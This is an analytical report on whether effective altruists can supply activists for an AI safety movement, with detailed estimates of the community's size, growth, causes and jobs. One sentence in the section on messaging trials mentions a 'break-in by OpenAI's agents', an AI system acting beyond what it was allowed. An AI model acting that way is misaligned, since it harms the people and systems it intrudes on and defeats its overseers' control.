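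Motives matter even more when a movement asks for unpaid work. One person's evening of phone calls hardly changes the chance that a law will pass, so a purely selfish supporter has little reason to help and can leave the work to others. An effective altruist who gives equal weight to eight billion lives can think that a tiny chance of helping is worth the evening. This is an advantage, but other movements have found activists without it. Da Rui and Fournes cite the sociologist Doug McAdam's study of Freedom Summer, a dangerous civil rights campaign in 1964. Everyone who applied believed in the cause, and those who went differed from those who didn't mainly in having friends taking part and some experience of organising.

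Effective altruist ethics hasn't reliably produced activists either. Elmore complained that effective altruists stayed away from her protests and then cited the small turnout as a reason to dismiss a pause. She also said that people who really understand AI safety "tend to not like protesting". Her account of the community may be too negative, since one forum member replied that her AI posts were well received there on average and that PauseAI ranked highly in the forum's 2024 donation vote.

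A more serious objection is psychological. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that although nearly everyone wants to survive, talk of extinction seldom moves them to act. People avoid reminders of their own death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle to engage with a danger unlike anything they have experienced. The researchers suspect that existing AI safety advocates are unusual in being able to think about such a threat and keep working. If so, few people may have the temperament to campaign against extinction, and recruiting more effective altruists would help only to the extent that they have it.

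The number of effective altruists therefore doesn't limit how many people can support AI safety. But it might limit how many will work hard on extinction risk, which matters a great deal if that is the movement's only concern.

### One issue or many

PauseAI wants a movement that is open to anyone but makes a single demand. PauseAI US trains volunteers to speak plainly to their representatives about human extinction, and it has founded more than 50 local groups in 25 states. To keep its message consistent, the international federation bars national chapters from contradicting a short set of founding documents, and the central organisation can withdraw their right to use the name. Even so, a 2026 PauseAI campaign, "AI is not just coming for your job", used worries about employment to start a conversation about catastrophe.

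McCoy and Sherman would go much further and build a coalition around jobs, children, surveillance and data centres. Sherman's main concern is extinction, and he calls these other subjects "side roads" to the same destination. McCoy considers them symptoms of one problem, which is that a small group of investors and executives is gathering enormous, unchecked power. In McCoy's view, losing control of AI would be the last stage of something people can already see at work and in their neighbourhoods.

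The evidence that most challenges PauseAI's version is a randomised trial that Social Change Lab ran in March 2026. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, an EA Forum post, reports that human extinction mobilised the 3,467 British adults in the trial less than any other AI harm tested. PauseAI could reply that people usually join movements through friends, over months, which a short reading exercise can't capture. The trial also predates that summer's break-in by OpenAI's agents, which may have made the danger easier to imagine.

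The main difficulty for the coalition is the one Leicht raised, that popular causes would crowd out severe risks. Transformer answered that extinction already comes last among the public's worries about AI, so campaigners may need allies to get it onto the agenda at all. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab told Transformer that climate groups can use very different tactics because they all want to limit warming. She was unsure whether Hollywood writers, neighbours of data centres and safety researchers could agree on one goal, but thought it might be possible if they met regularly. Party politics could also divide the coalition. De Simone wants to avoid "at all costs" the polarisation that overtook climate policy, but many of November's winning campaigns against technology companies were Democratic.

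Encode's experience is the best answer to Leicht so far. During the negotiations over SB 53, safety specialists got the bill to cover models that companies use only internally. These models matter a lot for loss of control, but parents and actors would have had little reason to ask about them. Encode began as a network of unpaid students and struggled to turn their energy into results, so it started bringing together groups that already had a stake in AI policy. A coalition may therefore need fewer new activists than a mass movement would, provided some specialists stay involved. But defending state laws was unusually easy to agree on, because each group only had to protect laws it already liked. To write a federal law, the groups would have to trade their demands against one another.

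Evidence that allies leave once they get what they came for would most weaken the case for a broad movement. Suppose a legislature passed strict rules on children's chatbots, and support for controls on the most advanced models then fell away. The coalition would have used up the public's anger on other problems, and a movement about extinction alone might be too small to replace the coalition. Da Rui and Fournes report a small sign of the opposite. PauseAI organised its London march in February 2026 jointly with groups concerned about present-day harms, and at the assembly afterwards, people who had come because of those harms ended up supporting a pause. However, these people had already chosen to march with PauseAI, so they may not be typical of potential allies.

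## How many effective altruists there are and how fast their number grows

Probably between 5,000 and 15,000 people worldwide give at least a tenth of their income or have chosen a career on effective altruist grounds, and the lower half of that range is more likely. Nobody has counted them directly, so the estimate combines a 2019 survey of the community, the Centre for Effective Altruism's records of who uses its programmes, and Giving What We Can's list of pledgers. Each source misses some committed people and includes some who aren't.

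### The 2019 survey

The most careful attempt to estimate the size of the whole community is several years old. In Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2019*, David Moss started from the roughly 2,500 effective altruists who had answered that year's survey and rated their own involvement from 1 to 5. People at level 3 had read or listened to several things about effective altruism and sometimes considered its principles when choosing a job or a charity. People at level 4 did so often and might have attended a conference. People at level 5 were heavily involved, for instance by running a local group or working for an effective altruist organisation. 926 respondents placed themselves at level 4 or 5, which Moss called highly engaged.

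To get from 926 to a total, Moss needed to know what share of highly engaged people had taken the survey. He looked for groups whose size he could find out some other way:

- In a poll of staff at three effective altruist organisations, 11 of the 28 who replied had taken the survey (39%).
- 613 respondents said they were members of the EA Forum, where 1,522 accounts had viewed at least one post in the previous six months (40%).
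- 907 respondents belonged to local groups, whose organisers estimated 2,124 regular attendees in all (43%).

He also compared the figures for five of the largest local groups. Since the results clustered around 40%, he divided 926 by 0.4 and got 2,315 highly engaged people.

The estimate depends heavily on that 40%. There would have been about 1,850 highly engaged people if 50% of them had taken the survey, 3,090 if 30% had, and 4,630 if 20% had. The close agreement between the groups is also limited evidence for the 40% figure. A poll of 28 people is compatible with a true rate from about 24% to 58%, and Moss suspected that local organisers had rounded their attendance up, which would make the real rate higher than 43%.

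A larger problem is that all of these people were easy to reach. Biologists use a similar method to count the fish in a lake. They mark and release a first catch of n₁ fish, then make a second catch of n₂. If m fish in the second catch are marked, the lake holds about n₁ × n₂ / m. This works only if the marked fish are no more likely than the others to be in the second catch. Forum readers and group members were surely more likely to come across the survey than someone who worked in a ministry and belonged to no group. If half of all highly engaged people were hard to reach in this way and only 20% of them answered, the overall response rate would be 30% and Moss's total would be about 800 people too low.

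To estimate the size of the whole community, Moss added people at level 3, but he had to guess what share of them the survey had reached. If it had reached 30%, the community had 4,758 members, and if it had reached 10%, there were 9,645. His model gave an average of about 6,500 and a 90% interval of 4,700 to 10,000. The interval is wide mostly because he didn't know how many moderately interested people had ignored the survey. Moss compared even the larger figures to the weekly attendance of a mid-ranking American mega-church.

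Others had reached quite different totals. David Nash estimated 500 to 2,000, counting people who went to several events a year or contributed to discussions online, along with some staff of effective altruist organisations. David Denkenberger noticed that 843 of Giving What We Can's 4,400 members, or 19%, had taken the 2018 survey. If 19% of all effective altruists had taken it, there were about 13,000 of them. Moss rejected this estimate, arguing that many Giving What We Can members probably had nothing to do with the community.

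He was right to leave such people out of an estimate of the community's size, but someone who gives a tenth of their income and never reads the forum is still a committed effective altruist. Denkenberger's figures give a rough idea of how many such people there were. If the survey reached 40% of the pledgers who were active in the community, there were about 2,100 active pledgers, and more than half of all pledgers were outside the community.

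### The Centre for Effective Altruism's tiers

The Centre for Effective Altruism counts the people who used its own programmes in a given year and sorts them by how much they did. It doesn't try to estimate the size of the whole community.

| Tier | What puts a person in it | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploring | One step in the year, such as viewing three pages of the introductory website, clicking a link in the newsletter or logging in to the EA Forum | 47,000 | 58,000 |
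| Taking part repeatedly | Attending a regional conference, finishing a course, or reading 20 forum posts and writing something | 8,000 | 10,000 |
| Starting to act | Mainly attending EA Global, the selective main conference, or being highly engaged in a group the Centre supports | 3,900 | 4,900 |
| Doing high-impact work | Having recently used the Centre's programmes and holding a recognisably high-impact job | 2,250 | 2,700 |

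The Centre counts someone in a tier if they did anything on that tier's list or qualified for a higher tier, so the 58,000 include the 10,000, who include the 4,900, who include the 2,700. Adding the four figures would count the most committed people four times. About 48,000 people explored the ideas in 2025 and went no further that year.

Most people in the lowest tier have done very little. About 40,000 of them qualified for it by viewing three pages of a website, and only 14,535 of the newsletter's roughly 60,000 subscribers clicked on anything during the year. The figure of 4,900 is the most useful for estimating an activist base, though it is imperfect. It can overcount because attending a conference isn't a commitment, as the Centre points out. The Centre includes attendees because its standard for admitting people to EA Global is close to the level of involvement it wants the tier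 to capture. The figure also omits committed people who skipped the conference that year, unless their jobs put them in the top tier. EA Global had 2,943 attendees in 2025 and the groups added at most about 360 more, so at least 1,500 of the 4,900 must have qualified in some other way, presumably mostly through their jobs.

The top tier leaves out people who do good mainly by donating, and people whose jobs don't look high-impact from outside. The Centre also lost access to part of the data in November 2025, so it extended the trend from earlier months to get its figure for that year.

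### Pledgers

Pledgers are easier to count because each has signed a pledge. Giving What We Can's *10,000 pledgers and the impact of strategic giving* (2025) announced the ten-thousandth active 10% Pledge in August 2025. A year later there were 11,153, according to Giving What We Can's *The 10% Pledge*. Infobae's *Estudiantes prometieron en 2009 donar el 10% de sueldo* (2026) reported the latest figure, almost 11,500 people in 120 countries, on November 30. Giving What We Can's *A powerful community of effective givers* gives the number as 11,476, plus 1,819 people on a trial pledge, who promise a percentage they choose, for six months to five years.

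"Active" means only that someone hasn't resigned, and people who stop giving rarely tell anyone. The ten-thousandth active pledger was number 10,294 on the list, so only about 300 people had cancelled or turned out to be duplicates in almost 16 years.

Some pledgers wouldn't call themselves effective altruists. Infobae reports that Dario Amodei signed in 2010, and AFP reports that he now distances himself from the movement. Someone who works on pandemic prevention because of effective altruism, but has never signed a pledge, may appear in the Centre's figures but not in Giving What We Can's.

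### How many pledgers keep giving

A recruit who drifts away after two years adds little to a movement's base. The best long-run evidence on retention comes from pledgers' donations. Whitfield (2025), in *Giving What We Can’s 2023–2024 Impact Evaluation*, grouped pledgers by the year they signed and checked how many recorded any donation with the organisation in each later year. About 59% did so in their first year. The share then dropped steeply and levelled off, and Whitfield fitted this curve to it:

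P(t) = 27.8% + 31.6% × 0.52ᵗ

Here t is the number of years since someone signed. The formula gives 44% after one year, 36% after two and 29% after five. People who kept recording gifts gave a fairly steady average of $8,500 a year. In its previous evaluation, Giving What We Can had found no decline in the average pledger's giving, because those who stayed gave more, which made up for those who left. Whitfield separated the two effects and relied on more recent pledgers, among whom the decline was clear.

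The pledge doesn't require anyone to report their gifts, and several long-standing pledgers have said publicly that they give every year but never get round to recording it. Whitfield's team therefore surveyed pledgers with no recorded donations in 2023. About 10% of them (48 people) answered, and 28 of those said they had given to highly effective charities that year. If the respondents were typical of pledgers with no recorded donations, nearly three quarters of all pledgers gave in 2023.

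The pledgers who replied probably weren't typical, since people who have kept a promise are happier to answer questions about it. The team emailed 50 of the non-respondents again and found 25 on LinkedIn. Six said how much they had given to highly effective charities, and all six said zero. Two others said they had donated but gave no amount. If those six were typical of all non-respondents, only about 5% of the non-respondents had given anything to such charities. Since about 35% of pledgers had recorded a donation, roughly 40% would then have given in 2023. Whitfield thought the share of non-respondents who gave was above zero, because some had probably just missed the survey, but much closer to 0% than to 45%.

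Six people is a very small sample. Their answers are statistically compatible with up to 46% of the remaining non-respondents having given, which would raise the overall share to about two thirds. A much higher share is hard to defend. The 40% includes anyone who gave at all, so the share giving a full tenth of their income must be lower. Some of those who gave nothing may return, however, since most of the people who answered the second survey said they had no income that year or planned to give later.

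When Giving What We Can posted a summary of the evaluation online, Vasco Grilo, a frequent critic of the community's statistics, objected to the published total. He had found that 34% of the people who pledged before 2022 had never reported a donation by February 2023. He thought it somewhat misleading to advertise nearly 10,000 lifetime members when perhaps a third were recording gifts. Whitfield replied that the website simply stated how many people had taken the pledge. That is true, but anyone using the figure to estimate how many people would stay active in a cause should discount it heavily.

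Giving What We Can's *2025 Impact evaluation* found that pledgers drop out faster than Whitfield had estimated, though those who stay give more over time. Whitfield's formula assumes that losses almost stop after about five years, but in earlier records, reporting kept falling by roughly 2–6% a year after the first steep drop. At 4% a year, a third of the remaining givers would be gone within another decade.

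People who try a smaller pledge first and then take the full one are much more likely to keep giving than pledgers in general, according to the 2025 evaluation. By mid-2025, only about one in ten trial pledgers had taken the full pledge. The trial may teach people to keep a promise, or it may just screen out those who wouldn't have kept it. If it mainly screens people, more trials would raise the share of pledgers who keep giving without adding many pledgers.

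Pledge records provide little evidence about retention in the wider community. The Centre's tiers don't show how many of the 4,900 people counted in 2025 were also counted in 2024. The total grew by 1,000 in 2025. If a fifth of the 2024 group dropped out, which is only an assumption, the Centre's programmes must have brought in nearly 1,800 new people.

### A reasonable range

The counts disagree mainly because they measure different things. Moss tried to count the members of a community, the Centre tracks the use of its services, and Giving What We Can records pledges to donate. Together they can put rough limits on the number of committed effective altruists.

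If Whitfield's 40% is roughly right, about 4,600 of the 11,500 pledgers donate in a typical year. About a third of the respondents to the 2018 survey had pledged, and if the same is true of the 4,900 people in the Centre's third tier, then about 3,300 of them haven't. Adding those to the 4,600 donors gives a total of a little under 8,000. The total would be 4,600 if everyone who had chosen a high-impact career were also among those donors, and 16,400 if every pledger kept the pledge and nobody in the third tier had signed one, but neither extreme is realistic.

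That estimate is rough. It overcounts by treating every conference-goer in the third tier as committed, and every pledger who gives anything as giving a tenth. But it leaves out people who chose their careers for effective altruist reasons and have no contact with the Centre, including some in AI safety who have dropped the name. It also leaves out people who give a tenth of their income without having signed a pledge. More than 24,000 people donated through GiveWell in 2017, and some of them surely gave that much. The total would exceed 15,000 only if there were several thousand such people.

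### Growth before and after FTX

Effective altruism grew very fast from almost nothing in its first decade. Twenty-three people took the pledge at its launch in November 2009. Membership had reached 300 by January 2013, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford-based charity receives more than $2.5 billion in pledges* (2022). Around the time of the 2019 survey it was 4,400, almost a fifteenfold increase in about six years. In the roughly seven years since, it has grown to about 2.6 times that number.

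Growth faltered after November 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was the most famous effective altruist in the world, and a jury later convicted him of fraud. He had been pledger number 1,888 at Giving What We Can, which decided that he had broken its community's rules and removed him from its public list. AFP describes steady growth up to that year and serious damage afterwards. The Centre recorded moderate declines in the use of most of its programmes in both 2023 and 2024.

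The total number of pledgers never fell, because hardly anyone resigns, but new pledges slowed after 2022. About 600 people took the pledge in 2023 and about 900 in 2024. The average for those two years was some 40% below the annual average for 2020–2022, which must therefore have been around 1,250.

FTX's collapse was probably a large part of the reason, though it is hard to say how large. Giving What We Can blamed part of the shortfall on slower growth in the wider movement, but also said that it had only begun to prioritize pledge growth in early 2024. At about the same time, people in AI safety were dropping the effective altruist label, and it was becoming possible to start a career in the field without first getting involved in effective altruism. These changes would have reduced attendance even without the scandal.

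### The recovery in 2025 and 2026

The Centre had aimed for growth of 7.5–10% in 2025 and achieved 20–25% in every tier, while its spending rose by only 0.4% on a like-for-like basis. Attendance at EA Global rose by 28%, and its virtual events drew more than twice as many people as the year before.

The EA Forum, however, barely grew. The number of people logging in rose by 1%, and the number who read at least 20 posts and wrote something fell from 1,809 to 1,798. Conferences and courses grow when organisers run more of them and advertise them better, while a forum's growth depends more on how many people want to take part. The 25% growth may therefore partly reflect the Centre reaching more of the people who were already interested. The Centre says it eventually aims to grow the whole community, and that it began by measuring its own programmes because it has the most influence over them.

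The recovery also looks smaller over a longer period. The Centre hasn't said exactly how far numbers fell in 2023 and 2024, but a tier that shrank by 10% in each of those years and then grew by 25% would end up only about 1% larger than in 2022.

About 1,100 people took the 10% Pledge in 2025, according to Giving What We Can's *Announcing our 2026 strategy* (2026). That was 24% more new pledges than in 2024, but fewer than the average for 2020–2022. More than 9,000 people had already signed, so the total number of pledgers grew by only 11–12%. Partnerships and booths at effective altruist conferences brought in about 30% of the new pledgers. Some of those people were already in the Centre's tiers when they signed, so growth in pledges partly overlaps with growth in the tiers.

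Giving What We Can aimed for about 1,500 new pledges in 2026. Its total rose by roughly 900, from 10,574 around the start of the year to 11,476 by late November. Resignations will have offset a few new pledges, and people do a lot of their giving in December, but the organisation would need an extraordinary month to reach its target. Trial pledges have grown proportionally faster, from 1,117 in mid-2025 to 1,819.

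There are no tier figures for 2026 yet. Zachary Robinson, the Centre's head, told AFP in November that the movement was "on an up right now", citing the turnout at October's EA Global in New York. He also thought this year's hostile attention had made people curious. He may be right, but the pledge figures don't show a surge so far. The pledge list grew by about 320 people between August and late November, the months of Coxon's resignation and the Trump administration's attacks, compared with about 1,150 in the year before that.

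### How long it would take to become large

If the 25% growth of 2025 continued, the number of people in the Centre's third tier would be 4,900 × 1.25ᵗ after t years, and would reach 100,000 after about 13.5 years, in the middle of 2039. This assumes more than 13 good years in a row, but there have been two poor years and one good one since FTX collapsed. It also assumes that recruiting stays as easy when the community is 20 times larger, although the people most likely to be interested tend to join first.

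A slower growth rate, measured over six years rather than one, is easier to defend. If the 2,315 highly engaged people of 2019 and the 4,900 of 2025 were the same sort of people, the group grew by about 13% a year, through both the boom before FTX collapsed and the slump after it. At that pace it would take 24 years to reach 100,000. The 13% is only a rough guide because the two figures come from different methods.

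Giving What We Can has a much bigger goal of 1 million pledgers, together giving $3 billion a year, by 2040. Reaching it from 11,500 at the end of 2026 would take an 87-fold increase in 14 years, or growth of about 38% a year, more than three times the 2025 rate. The table shows the total at the end of 2040 for this and slower growth rates, and how many people would be giving if 40% of pledgers did.

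| Assumption from 2027 onwards | Pledgers at end of 2040 | Giving in a typical year |
|---|---|---|
| 1,100 new pledgers every year | 27,000 | 11,000 |
| Total grows 11.5% a year | 53,000 | 21,000 |
| Total grows 25% a year | 260,000 | 105,000 |
| Total grows 38% a year | 1,000,000 | 400,000 |

The organisation planned to increase most of its main measures by 40% in 2026, which it said would put it on course for its 2040 goal. But a 40% annual rise in new pledges is different from a 40% annual rise in the total number of pledgers. If 1,500 people signed up in 2026 and the number of new pledges then rose by 40% every year, the total would reach only about 600,000 by the end of 2040 and would pass a million in 2042.

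The financial half of the goal, $3 billion from a million people, works out at $3,000 each, which is less than pledgers gave on average in 2024. They gave more than $50 million that year, or over $5,000 for every person on the list, including those who gave nothing. The organisation could therefore meet its financial goal even if a large share of its million pledgers had stopped giving. One very generous donor can make up for a hundred lapsed pledges, but this helps a political movement less, because it needs many people to attend meetings.

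Extrapolations like these also leave out sudden changes. FTX's collapse turned growth into decline within months, and a frightening AI accident or a popular film could do the reverse. Giving What We Can is trying to bring about a surge with long videos, a format that has already drawn a large audience to AI safety. But to reach a million pledgers, a success like that would have to persuade people to promise a tenth of their income for life, and their number would have to grow at a rate it hasn't reached since the pledge had very few members.

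Better data could narrow most of this uncertainty, and much of it already exists. The Centre and Giving What We Can could compare their lists under privacy protection and publish how many people are on both, which would replace the guess that a third of the 4,900 have pledged. If the next community survey asked people whether they were on each list, researchers could also estimate how many committed people are on neither. Measuring retention would require following a random sample of people who joined in the same year, whether or not they still came to events, and asking them annually about their jobs, incomes and donations. Because the people who have left are the ones who don't reply, researchers would have to follow up far more persistently than with a second email and a LinkedIn message.

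## Who effective altruists are and how many of them work on AI

Probably a few hundred effective altruists worldwide put AI first, are free to campaign in public and would do so regularly. This estimate starts from the 5,000 to 15,000 committed effective altruists and depends heavily on two shares that nobody has measured. Researchers know much more about members' backgrounds, causes and jobs.

### The 2024 survey

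Most of what is known about the make-up of the effective altruism community comes from the EA Survey, which has run eight times since 2014. Rethink Priorities ran the latest in 2024, and 2,078 people answered it. Respondents select themselves. About 29% came through a direct email, 18.5% through 80,000 Hours and 14.6% through Astral Codex Ten, a blog popular with rationalists.

The survey's main weakness is that nobody knows how representative it is, because there is no record of the community's true make-up to compare it with. Researchers suspect that less involved people are the most likely to be missing. The results also depend on which websites link to the survey. A quarter of respondents said Astral Codex Ten had been important in getting them involved, but the figure drops to 17% without the people who found the survey there.

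Nothing more recent is available. In February 2026, Rethink Priorities published Ballan's *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?*, which summarizes the findings on causes, and a reader asked why there had been no survey in 2025.

Of the 2024 respondents, 68.8% were men and 26.3% women. The share of men was 75.9% in 2014 but has hardly changed since 2018. Three quarters of respondents were white, down from 83% in 2018. The average age has risen by five years since 2014, to 32.4, partly because people now join at an older age. The newest members were about 28 when they first got involved. More than half of respondents had full-time jobs, and fewer than a quarter were students.

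Almost 80% of those who named a university had been to one of the world's top 200, and nearly 30% to one of the top 25. The group is most unusual in its diet, with a quarter vegan and another fifth vegetarian, so many of them accept daily inconvenience for ethical reasons. If few of them campaign, it is probably not because they are generally unwilling to inconvenience themselves.

70% placed themselves on the left or centre-left, 12% in the centre and 4.5% on the right, while 7% were libertarian. The small share on the right matters in the United States, where a movement needs people whom Republican politicians will see as their own voters. If 4.5% of 8,000 committed effective altruists worldwide were on the right, that would be about 360 people, and most of them would probably care more about a cause other than AI.

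### Who stopped answering after 2022

The number of survey respondents fell by about 40% between 2022 and 2024, from 3,245 to 1,916 among those who answered the question on gender. This may not mean that people left the community in large numbers after FTX, because the totals probably depend a good deal on how widely other organisations promote the survey. The number of respondents fell by almost the same proportion between 2018 and 2020, from 2,651 to 1,621, while the community was growing, and then doubled by 2022. Use of the Centre for Effective Altruism's programmes fell only moderately between 2022 and 2024.

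One reader of the results suspected that left-wing members had quit over the community's scandals. Rethink Priorities tested this by matching people across the 2022 and 2024 surveys, which it could do because just over 90% of respondents had logged in or given an email address. About 77% of those on the left in 2022 did not reappear in 2024, compared with 73% on the centre-left and 74% in the centre. The rate was higher on the right and centre-right, at around 85%, but that group had only 79 people in 2022.

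Of the 228 left-wing respondents who took both surveys, 61 had moved to the centre-left by the second, which is about enough to account for the fall in the left's share. There is little sign that left-wing people were leaving the community.

The disappearance rates can't be treated as dropout rates, because people who stayed in the community may have ignored the second survey. But a smaller survey at the turn of 2023–24 did find declining satisfaction, according to a summary on the Longterm Wiki. Respondents complained, among other things, of too much emphasis on AI and existential risk. If people left for that reason, effective altruism would have fewer members, but a campaign about AI would not lose potential recruits.

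### How people join

Personal contacts were the most common way of first hearing about effective altruism (17.9%), followed by 80,000 Hours (15.8%) and books, articles or blog posts (12.7%). Local and university groups introduced about 8%, and three people said they found the community by reading about the FTX scandal. In the 2014 survey, 39% of respondents had first heard of effective altruism through LessWrong, compared with less than a tenth now.

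Friends matter most for getting deeply involved in effective altruism, as opposed to just hearing about it. Among highly engaged respondents, 61% said personal contact with other effective altruists had been important, compared with 26.5% of the less engaged. 40.5% of the highly engaged said the same of groups, compared with 19% of the less engaged.

Rethink Priorities also read 1,196 written answers to see how often deliberate recruitment had played a part. In 31% of cases, someone had promoted effective altruism, for instance with an advertisement or a talk. In another 24%, the person had found material by effective altruists, such as a book, without anyone promoting it to them. In the remaining 45%, the person had heard of effective altruism in some other way, often from a friend.

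These routes mostly reach people like those already in the community. Graduates tend to be friends with graduates, and career advice from 80,000 Hours appeals mainly to people with several good careers open to them. 80,000 Hours does bring in a somewhat more racially varied group than the other routes, since 22% of non-white respondents first heard of effective altruism there, compared with 13% of white respondents. But none of these routes resembles a union branch, a church or a parents' association, where other movements have found large numbers of people who already know each other.

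### How many put AI first

Pedersen and Moss (2025), in *EA Survey 2024 Cause Prioritization*, asked respondents to rate each cause on a five-point scale from "not any resources" to "top priority". About 70% gave one of the two highest ratings to AI risks, and a similar share gave one to global health and poverty. AI was a top priority for 35% and global health for 30%. Only the ratings for AI and animal welfare have risen since 2022.

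Respondents could call several causes a top priority, and some must have, because the shares for AI, global health, animal welfare (21%), biosecurity (15%) and mental health (5%) already add up to 106%. The share who put AI above everything else is therefore lower than 35%, though it isn't clear by how much.

Engagement predicts these priorities better than age, gender or ethnicity. Highly engaged respondents rated AI and animal welfare higher than less engaged respondents did, and climate change and global poverty lower. When asked how to divide the community's resources, highly engaged respondents gave 38.9% to longtermist causes, including global catastrophic risks, and 29.6% to helping people alive today. Less engaged respondents gave 29.7% to longtermist causes and 45.8% to helping people alive today.

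One reader objected that the longtermist category might miss many people who worry about AI, since a person can fear AI in the next ten years without being a longtermist. Pedersen and Moss found that people who rated AI highly gave nearly twice as much to the longtermist category as those who did not, so the category probably doesn't miss many of them.

The community's leaders also favour a mix of causes. Rethink Priorities surveyed 25 people at a 2024 meeting of organisations that build the community. On average, they wanted 26.8% of the community's money to go to AI over the next five years, but individual answers ranged from about 5% to 45%. They leaned slightly against promoting AI safety more than other effective altruist ideas. Support for doing so had fallen since 2023, though the attendees had also changed.

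Members who put AI first also don't necessarily support the same demands. Olvera (2026) wrote in *Effective Altruism is about asking questions* that many members, even those working in AI safety, don't believe AI will kill everyone.

### How many work on AI

Effective altruists are much more likely to have changed their jobs than to have joined a campaign. Research was the most common career strategy in 2024, at 18.5%, followed by earning to give at 15%, up from 10.2% in 2022. Among highly engaged respondents, 42.4% said their main approach to doing good was full-time work on a cause they thought impactful, compared with 11.7% of less engaged respondents, who were much more likely to name effective giving.

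These figures suggest that roughly 700 to 950 effective altruists work on AI. If 42.4% of the 4,900 people in the Centre's third tier work full time on an impactful cause, that is about 2,100 people. The Centre counted 2,700 in high-impact jobs. The estimate assumes that 35% of either group work on AI, in line with the share who call it a top priority, though a person's job needn't match their favourite cause.

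*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, an EA Forum post from September 2025, is the newest itemised count of the whole AI safety workforce. Its author searched for organisations with the help of Google's Gemini and estimated staff numbers from their websites. The post counts about 600 full-time equivalents in technical research and 500 in policy, advocacy and other non-technical work. The same author's 2022 estimate was 400 in total.

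The list overcounts some groups and omits others. It includes Apart Research twice, once with 10 people and once with 40. A researcher at a Cambridge centre on the list commented that perhaps a quarter of the centre's 25 staff did relevant work. Others pointed out that the list omits Chinese research institutes and many academics who work on safety without belonging to a safety organisation.

The forum post also seems to miss most of the safety staff at the big AI companies. The column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* (Olson, 2026) draws on a count of about 373 safety staff at four companies. About 200 of them are at OpenAI, where the forum post's figure is 25. Using these figures for the companies raises the post's total to nearly 1,400.

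The workforce has grown since. In October 2026 LinkedIn reported that demand for AI safety hires had risen 91% in a year, according to Segye Ilbo's *성능 경쟁 커질수록 통제도 과제…‘AI 안전’ 인력 찾는 기업들*. This figure measures vacancies, not the number of people employed, and LinkedIn's definition includes staff who build safeguards into ordinary products. A total of between 1,500 and 3,000 people seems reasonable for late 2026.

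No survey has established how many of these people are effective altruists. If 700 to 950 are, they make up between a quarter and two thirds of the field. The leaders at the 2024 meeting would apparently like that share to fall. The statement about AI they agreed with most strongly was that the field should include many more people who are not into effective altruism.

### What their employers allow

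An effective altruist who took a job at an AI company to make its models safer can't easily protest against the company. In the 2025 list, about 22% of the workforce worked at AI companies or in government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute and the European AI Office. The share is about 37% using Olson's figures for the companies.

Employees of AI companies can take some public action. More than a thousand of them signed the July letter on pacing, and Google DeepMind staff in London are trying to form a union, partly to influence how the company uses its technology (NDTV Profit's *Ex-Googlers Are Planning AI-Human Hybrid To Prevent Rogue Models*). But Alex Turner, a safety researcher at DeepMind, objected to the company's defence contracts and later resigned, according to the same article. The research group Palisade published interviews about extinction risk with people from the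 AI companies, most of them former employees. Zvi, in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, attributed the shortage of current employees mainly to workplace culture, and sometimes to a lack of permission, especially at Anthropic.

Civil servants usually have to stay out of public campaigns on the policies they handle. Think tank staff may be allowed to protest but worry about losing access to officials.

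Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, argued that the community is too close to the AI companies, and too open to handing the future over to AI, to lead the opposition. The personal ties are close. GiveWell's co-founder Holden Karnofsky, for example, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei, AFP reported. Such ties don't show what the several thousand ordinary members think, most of whom don't work for an AI company. But they make it likely that some prominent members would support a campaign for regulation and balk at one that named Anthropic as the opponent.

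### How many could campaign

The table multiplies the number of committed effective altruists by the share who put AI first, the share whose work leaves them free to campaign, and the share who would volunteer regularly to campaign, say once a month for a year.

| Step | Low | Middle | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Committed effective altruists | 5,000 | 8,000 | 15,000 | Estimate from surveys, programme records and pledges |
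| Put AI first | 30% | 35% | 45% | Survey figure in the middle, guesses on either side |
| Free to campaign | 60% | 80% | 90% | Guess, based loosely on where AI safety staff work |
| Willing to do so regularly | 10% | 20% | 40% | Guess |
| **People available** | **90** | **450** | **2,400** | |

Only the 35% figure is a measurement, and it describes everyone who answered the survey. The figure for committed people might be higher, because highly engaged respondents care more about AI, or lower, because many pledgers have little contact with the community and signed up to fight poverty.

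The 80% figure leaves out two groups of effective altruists who put AI first. One is safety staff at companies and government bodies. If they make up a third of the 700 to 950 effective altruists working on AI, they number about 300, or roughly a tenth of the 2,800 who put AI first. The figure allows another tenth for people in unrelated government posts, at technology firms, or in jobs that depend on good relations with government or those firms.

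The share of people willing to take part is the weakest step in the estimate, and each additional ten percentage points adds about 220 people to the middle figure. Holly Elmore's complaint that effective altruists stayed away from her protests suggests the share is low. But those protests called for a pause in AI development, and people who dislike that demand might still visit a legislator about audits.

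People might campaign on AI even if it isn't their first priority. Counting everyone who rates it a top or near-top priority would double the middle estimate to about 900. However, volunteers who care most about malaria or factory farming probably already have another cause to spend their free time on.

If the 450 each gave three hours a week, together they would do as much work as 34 full-time employees. If they all lived in the United States and were spread across PauseAI US's local groups, each group would gain fewer than nine people. That would make a real difference to a small organisation, but few members of Congress would hear from a noticeable number of constituents.

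### The roles they fill well and badly

The community is best at supplying experts. It recruits from leading universities and favours research careers, and AI safety training programmes are also geared towards research. Research fellowships were expected to turn out 2,000 to 2,500 people in 2026, more than the number of full-time staff counted in the field in 2025. Some accept fewer than 3% of applicants.

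The effective altruism community can also supply donors to an AI safety movement, and the growth in earning to give helps. But less engaged effective altruists are the most likely both to contribute mainly by giving and to prefer global health.

Few of the field's staff work on public campaigns. The nine organisations classed as advocacy groups in the 2025 list had 79 full-time staff, about 7% of the total, including 20 at PauseAI. One of the nine, the AI Futures Project, is known mainly for its forecasts. Experienced managers and organisers are hard to find across the field. Employers complain that applicants tend to be either committed but junior, or senior but not especially concerned about AI risk.

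Leaders know about the gap. At the 2024 meeting, they rated leadership, management, policy expertise and media experience among the most valuable skills to recruit for, and philosophical training among the least. In a February 2026 survey of 59 leaders in AI safety and related fields, advocacy was among the areas they most often chose for significantly more resources, while technical safety research came tenth out of 14. One attendee complained that the organisers had mostly invited people with similar views, but this makes the result more striking, because the invitees were close to effective altruism and its research organisations.

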